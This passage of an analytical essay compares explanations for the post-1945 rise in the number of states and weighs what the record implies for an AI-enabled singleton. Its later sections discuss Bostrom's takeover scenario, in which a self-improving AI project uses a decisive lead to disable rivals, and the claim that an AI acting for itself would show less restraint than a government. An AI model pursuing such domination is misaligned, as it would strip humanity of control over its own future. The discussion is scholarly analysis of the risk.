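The weakness of the empires explains the timing better. The Second World War left Britain, France and the Netherlands short of money, and Japan had already driven European governments out of much of Southeast Asia. Wars in Indonesia, Indochina and Algeria then showed how hard it would be to keep the colonies. Portugal held on until 1974, when army officers tired of colonial wars overthrew the government, and its five African colonies were all independent by the end of 1975. The collapse of the Soviet Union turned one state into fifteen. Part of this fits the economists' account, since an empire that can no longer suppress its subjects needs the consent of more of them.

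But a weak empire can also lose its territory to a stronger one. After the First World War, Germany's African colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces mostly passed to Britain and France. After the Second World War, no new empire took over most of the colonies, partly because governments had come to accept self-determination, the principle that a people may choose its own government. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that a territory's lack of preparation should never be a pretext for delaying its independence. Papanikos cites the political scientists Robert Jackson and Mark Zacher on this change in the rules of recognition. The change weakened the link between size and survival that the economic model depends on, because a state could now keep its recognition even if it couldn't pay for a government or an army.

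Self-determination also explains the slowdown after the mid-1990s, but the trade model does not. Governments granted the right to colonies, within their existing borders, and were far less willing to grant it to minorities inside independent states. African governments agreed in 1964 to keep the borders they had inherited. Once few colonies remained, new states could come only from existing ones breaking up, which their governments usually resist. In a version of Spolaore's three-region example in which the Centre fights to keep the union, the other two regions have only an even chance of leaving when h equals f.

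A third change is that few states have lost their independence by force since 1945, which Fazal attributes largely to a norm against conquest. There are exceptions, such as North Vietnam's absorption of South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition drove it out within seven months. The rarity of conquest may also explain why Graber's rule, by which war and crowding should produce larger and fewer polities, failed in the twentieth century. Wars continued, but the winners seldom annexed the losers. The end of conquest could not create any states by itself, but it allowed the states created by decolonization to survive, when in the nineteenth century stronger neighbours would have absorbed many of them.

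It is hard to say how much of this was due to norms. The United States and the Soviet Union, the two strongest states after 1945, each had their own reasons to oppose the European empires, and a principle will look more influential than it is when it suits the strongest states.

### Human development as an explanation

Papanikos instead argues that the number of states rose because richer and better educated populations can more easily afford a state and have a stronger desire to govern themselves. He combines income per person, literacy and a human rights index into one measure of development, and regresses the logarithm of the number of states on it for the years 1820 to 2020. A rise of one standard deviation in development is associated with about 33 percent more states. Once he includes development, the time trend is not significant, but a separate term for the years from 1960 is.

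The regression has only 21 observations, one per decade. Papanikos warns that the correlation could still be spurious, and that independence may cause development as well as result from it. Time and the post-1960 term alone account for 96.7 percent of the variation, and adding the development measure raises this only to 97.5 percent.

A more serious problem is that the data include only countries that are independent today. This gives 36 states in 1820, compared with the 125 that Gancia and colleagues use, and hides the nineteenth-century fall in the number of states. Between 1820 and 1910, the actual number fell by more than half while income, literacy and human rights all improved. Development therefore coincided with a decline in the number of states for most of the first century of the data.

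The post-1960 term is also less informative than it looks, because it mostly reflects the fact that decolonization happened. It is zero through 1950 and then takes the full value of the time index, so it raises the predicted number of states by more than 60 percent in a single step in 1960. The equation also fits recent decades badly, since it implies growth of about 14 percent between 2000 and 2020, or some 26 new states, when there were only four.

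### If trade closes or conquest returns

The explanations agree that the number of states rose but disagree about what would reverse the rise.

| Explanation | If trade closes | If conquest returns |
|---|---|---|
| Economics of state size | Fewer, larger states | Fewer, larger states |
| Trade and unions (Gancia and colleagues) | Less need for unions to regulate trade | Empires again, if unions fail to secure markets |
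| Weak empires and norms | Little change | Weak states disappear |
| Development (Papanikos) | Little direct effect | Fewer new states, but the demand for them remains |

Closing trade would probably reduce the number of states slowly, if at all. In the voting model, countries merge only if a majority in each agrees, and existing governments have a strong interest in surviving. A more protectionist world could therefore still have 195 states, with the small ones poorer. Small states also have the most to lose from protection, so when there are many of them, many governments want trade to stay open. Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, finds that a world of large protectionist countries and a world of small open ones can each sustain themselves, and that everyone is better off in the second. A big enough shock could move the world from one to the other.

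The recent evidence is thin. Trade openness fell by almost 5 points between 2010 and 2020, though 2020 was a pandemic year. The number of states rose by one over the same period and had not fallen by January 2026, so slower trade has not led states to merge so far. In *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?* (E-International Relations, 2015), Alesina and Spolaore expected demand for independence to stay high as long as the world remained democratic, peaceful and open. On their theory, the rise could reverse if those conditions changed.

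Conquest could reduce the number much faster. Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine as one reason for renewed interest in how borders form. Russia has annexed Ukrainian territory, but Ukraine was still on the list of states in January 2026, and the loss of provinces does not change the count. The count would fall if the wholesale conquests of the late nineteenth century resumed. The states most at risk would be those that depend more on recognition than on their own armies, and decolonization created many of them.

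## What the record implies for a singleton made possible by AI

Big Think's *The “singleton hypothesis” predicts the future of humanity* mentions nationalism and tariff wars as possible signs that unification has reversed. In an email to the magazine, Bostrom replied that he sees little evidence about the long term in "year-to-year (or even decade-to-decade) political jitters". His reply also applies to the growth in the number of states, though he was not discussing it, because that growth has lasted only eight decades.

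### Whether eighty years is too short to matter

The rise in the number of states since 1945 covers a little over 2 percent of the time since Carneiro's peak in 1500 BC. Taagepera's area-based series contains much larger swings, so this rise cannot by itself refute a trend of millennia. The same standard applies to evidence for the trend. The number of states fell from 1820 to 1912, a period only about a decade longer than the rise since 1945, and if one change is noise, the other probably is too. Evidence for the trend would then have to come from longer periods, but Taagepera found no lasting consolidation after AD 100 when he measured by population.

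Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for measuring the length of the record. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) estimates that around 5000 BC the human economy took two centuries to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level, and that it now grows by that much every ninety minutes. If political change has sped up by even a small fraction as much, the decades since 1945 gave states more opportunities to merge than several ancient centuries did.

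Bostrom does not say how long a reversal would have to last to count. One reasonable test is the effective number of polities by population. If it climbed well above the 15 it reached in 1995 and stayed there for several centuries, the long decline would seem to have ended. A return of conquest would give a quicker test. If large states again tried to annex their neighbours and still failed to grow, Carneiro's mechanism would no longer be working.

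### A worked update

An example with invented numbers can show how much the rise in the number of states since 1945 should change someone's opinion. Suppose that in 1945 a person who knows the earlier record considers three hypotheses. Under steady consolidation, the number of states falls in nearly every century. Under consolidation with long reversals, it falls over millennia but can rise for a century or more. Under no trend, it has no long-run direction. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed rise under that hypothesis, then divides by the sum of the three products, which is 32.5 percent here.

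| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of the rise | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady consolidation | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Consolidation with long reversals | 40% | 40% | 16% | 49% |
| No trend | 30% | 50% | 15% | 46% |

The rise in the number of states nearly rules out steady consolidation but hardly helps distinguish between the other two hypotheses. The result for steady consolidation is fairly robust. One could argue that some rise was likely under any hypothesis, because the number of states was near a low point in 1945. But tripling the probability of the rise under steady consolidation from 5 to 15 percent still leaves that hypothesis with a probability of only 13 percent.

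The comparison between the other two hypotheses is more sensitive to the assumed probabilities. If the rise had a 20 percent chance under consolidation with long reversals, instead of 40, the final probability of that hypothesis would be 33 percent and that of no trend would be 61. The right figure depends on how often consolidation has reversed for this long before, and the many empires that broke up in Taagepera's record suggest that it has done so often. Distinguishing the two hypotheses further requires evidence about causes, such as whether conquest has ended for good.

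### The argument from a decisive lead

The growth in the number of states since 1945 is evidence only against predicting a singleton by extrapolating from a historical trend. Bostrom's argument from a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, does not depend on such a trend.

The path to such a singleton starts with an AI system good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own progress than its developers and the rest of the world combined, and progress accelerates. Whether one project ends up far ahead depends on how long its lead is compared with the time needed to go from human-level ability to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably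 advance together.

In Bostrom's intermediate example, AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the crossover, after which the system itself drives most of its further improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would therefore finish three months before its nearest rival reached the crossover. It could use that time to disable the rival and make its lead permanent, whether the world had 50 states or 500.

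History is still relevant to parts of the argument, such as how fast technology spreads. China kept the secret of silk for over two thousand years, and Europeans took more than a thousand years to master porcelain. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile, Bostrom estimates that the United States and the Soviet Union were between one month and five years apart. A lead of that length would be decisive if AI went from human level to superintelligence in weeks, but probably harmless if that took decades. The argument therefore depends mostly on the speed of that advance, which cannot be estimated from the historical record.

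Whether a lead in AI would produce a singleton also depends on whether the leader would use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated threatening or launching a first strike. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and no great power could have vetoed penalties for violations. Stalin rejected it. No singleton formed, and India and Pakistan became independent while the monopoly lasted.

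Bostrom expects an AI with a decisive lead to show less restraint than a government would. Governments rarely gamble everything for more territory, they fear irreversible mistakes, and members of a group that seizes power have to worry that a smaller group will then turn on them. A single AI agent need not share any of these concerns. This is a fair point about an AI that acts for itself, but a government that used AI as a tool would still have most of these reasons for caution.

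The last step is keeping control, and the rise in the number of states since 1945 is direct evidence about that step. France and the Netherlands had far better weapons than the independence movements in Algeria and Indonesia, and both lost those colonies. A singleton has to prevent internal threats as well as external ones, so winning a war would not be enough.

A singleton could also form by agreement. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) warns that advanced AI could lead to weapons that are cheap to build and able to destroy humanity. It suggests that preventing this might require stronger global governance, or an actor with a decisive strategic advantage that could stabilise the world. That is a reason to want such an actor, but not a reason to expect one. The number of states matters a little here, because every extra party to a treaty can hold out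 for better terms, but the first treaty might need only the few states with advanced AI.

### How AI could change the size of states

In the Alesina–Spolaore model, cheaper administration favours more states rather than a world government. If AI cut the fixed cost of a government by three quarters everywhere, the efficient number of states would double.

If AI made government cheaper, that would favour larger states only if AI reduced heterogeneity costs by more than it reduced the cost of government. Heterogeneity costs are the disadvantages of putting people with different preferences under one government. AI might reduce them if automatic translation and services tailored to each region made a distant government easier to live under. It could also increase them, for example if persuasive AI systems hardened religious or national differences.

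The biggest change might be in how many subjects a ruler has to keep content. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, which are software models of individual human brains. A government could test one emulation thoroughly for loyalty, save its state, and run billions of copies as soldiers, police and officials. It could replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, so that none had time to change its mind. Each of the remaining residents could have a copy watching them. Shulman calls a group of emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims a superorganism.

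Bostrom extends the idea to other digital agents. Large organisations waste effort because their members pursue their own interests, and agents that all shared one final goal would avoid this. To create such agents, a designer has to be able to choose what they want. Copying an agent is not enough, since a copy of a selfish agent cares about itself and not about the original.

Loyal digital staff would prevent some of the ways empires have ended. Portugal's empire fell after its own officers turned against the government, and Coosa lost tribute because it had left conquered chiefs in office. In the earlier numerical example of the Alesina–Spolaore model, rulers would do best with a single world state once they needed the consent of less than 1 percent of their people. However, digital staff would also help the ruler of a small state hold on to it, so they would make secession harder everywhere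 without by themselves making conquest easier.

AI could make small states easier or harder to defend. Nuclear weapons already let a small state threaten a large one, and cheap autonomous weapons might give more states that power, which in the economic model would raise the number of states. Bostrom also noted in 2005 that wider use of cryptography could make a centralised singleton harder to form. But Shulman points out that a superorganism might accept losing 90 percent of its members in a nuclear exchange, because it could replace them. The threat of retaliation would then protect its neighbours much less.

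### Whether greater uncertainty favours a singleton

Bostrom concedes that these changes could favour fragmentation. He adds that the greater uncertainty may itself be a reason to think a singleton more likely than one otherwise would.

Greater uncertainty raises the chance of a singleton only for someone who starts out thinking one unlikely. Suppose the future degree of political integration follows a bell curve, and a singleton forms if integration passes some threshold. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, the chance of a singleton is about 2 percent, and doubling the spread of the curve raises it to 16 percent. If the threshold is half a standard deviation below the average, the chance is 69 percent, and doubling the spread lowers it to 60 percent. In 2005 Bostrom thought a singleton more likely than not, so greater uncertainty should make him less confident.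 His 2014 remark concerns a world in which several powers have already come through the arrival of machine intelligence, where a low starting estimate is easier to defend.

A better defence of the claim relies on permanence. Bostrom's 2005 note suggests that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever, in which case it has to form only once. If the chance of that is 5 percent in each century, the probability that one forms within two thousand years is 64 percent. At 10 percent per century, it is 88 percent. Anything that made politics more volatile could raise the chance per century, even if the number of states were not falling. The weakness of this defence is that no empire has been permanent so far. Fragmentation might also become permanent, since Shulman notes that it may be too late to form a singleton once intelligent life has dispersed into space.

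### A forecast of world governance within two centuries

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper for the Institute for Futures Studies, expect a world system of governance to emerge within one or two centuries. They define it as institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A world state would qualify, but so would a union of states as closely tied as the European Union. Their forecast could therefore come true without a singleton.

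Jebari and Adler find support in three schools of international relations. Realists think that states compete for security because no authority stands above them. After 1945 some realists concluded that states would gain by surrendering to a common power, because nuclear weapons let even a small state destroy a large one. The political scientist Daniel Deudney instead proposes institutions through which states would restrain one another's weapons without merging. Constructivists give more weight to ideas and identity, and here they rely on Wendt, whose theory allows for periods of fragmentation on the way to a world state. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to strengthen one another until war becomes almost impossible. Most of these routes leave existing states in place, so growth in the number of states is little evidence against them.

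The evidence for the timing is weaker. Jebari and Adler point to fifty years of growth in international institutions, and to a rise in trade from about 25 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022. But if eighty years of growth in the number of states is too short a record to matter, these fifty-year records are too short as well. Trade is also an awkward choice of evidence, because in the economists' models more trade leads to more states.

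Jebari and Adler respond to the worry that a world system might not last by saying that Wendt, Deudney and other theorists expect their preferred arrangements to be stable, which is not much reassurance. John Mearsheimer, a realist, argues that oceans make it too difficult for any state to dominate the whole world. Jebari and Adler answer that drones, satellites, nuclear-powered fleets and cyberattacks reach much farther than the British Empire could. That is true, but Britain reached India without trouble and had difficulty holding it.

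### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might also gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that two countries growing at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. If AI could do all work, including physical work, a country could turn output into more labour and labour into more output, and its growth rate might rise as it grew. The essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect a large acceleration. It models the possibility with the equation:

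Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − cY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and c sets the pace of growth. If one country starts with twice the output of another, it has six times the other's output by the time its own has grown fivefold, and the ratio keeps rising.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade freely grow as a single bloc, so a leader with 25 percent of world output would fall behind if the other 75 percent traded with one another. To outgrow the rest, a country would need more than half of world output. The United States could reach that share, according to the essay, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent.

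The essay finds imitation a more serious obstacle, since followers can copy what the leader has to invent. It tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely case is an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Even then, the allies would have to trust one another, because if 51 members of a group of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then leave the other 25 behind.

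The Industrial Revolution, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest, is a useful precedent. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with that period and sets out a policy of American dominance in AI. That earlier divergence coincided with the steep fall in the number of states between 1820 and 1912, so a technological gap between countries can lead to consolidation. But the consolidation produced several rival empires, other countries caught up with Britain, and most of the conquered territories later became independent.

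Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models two competing blocs and asks when an early lead in AI lasts. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use produces data and income that improve the AI further. Even if AI cannot improve itself, the lead can grow when:

βρ > λₓλ_z

In this condition, β is how strongly use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and the two λs are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would change on their own. If each gap would close at 20 percent a year, βρ only has to exceed 0.04. In the simulations, a shortage of hardware usually interrupts this feedback loop.

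Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. The follower caught up in about 20 percent of them. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the scenario, the leader's income was at least a hundred times the follower's after twenty years. These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the values. For example, AI progress was self-reinforcing in 96 percent of the hundredfold cases. Sytsma drew the value that controls this evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and progress is self-reinforcing whenever the value is above zero, so more than 60 percent of the draws were self-reinforcing by assumption. The simulations do show that a lead can become permanent under a wide range of conditions, and that a follower does better to respond early.

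### How few states hold frontier AI

Only two states are close to being able to try any of this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated in November 2026, places the United States and China far ahead of every other country. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Taagepera's formula gives an effective number of about 1.7 for these shares, compared with about 14 by population. By this measure, power is far more concentrated than the count of states suggests.

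But the United States government does not fully control the country's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The government would have to direct these companies before it could use their computers for a national strategy, though Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project that seemed close to a decisive lead. The country also depends on others for hardware. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres there, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but one company in Taiwan, which is not among the usual 195 states, makes almost every leading AI chip.

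The American lead in AI models is small. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and that the top American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. The two countries have so far imitated each other fast enough to prevent either from gaining a decisive advantage, although a small gap could still matter if progress became much faster.

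Other countries are much less likely to catch up. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that if AI comes to dominate economic and strategic affairs, countries without their own frontier AI may permanently lose the ability to compete. Even then, the number of states could stay at 195, because a country that loses its influence still counts as a state.
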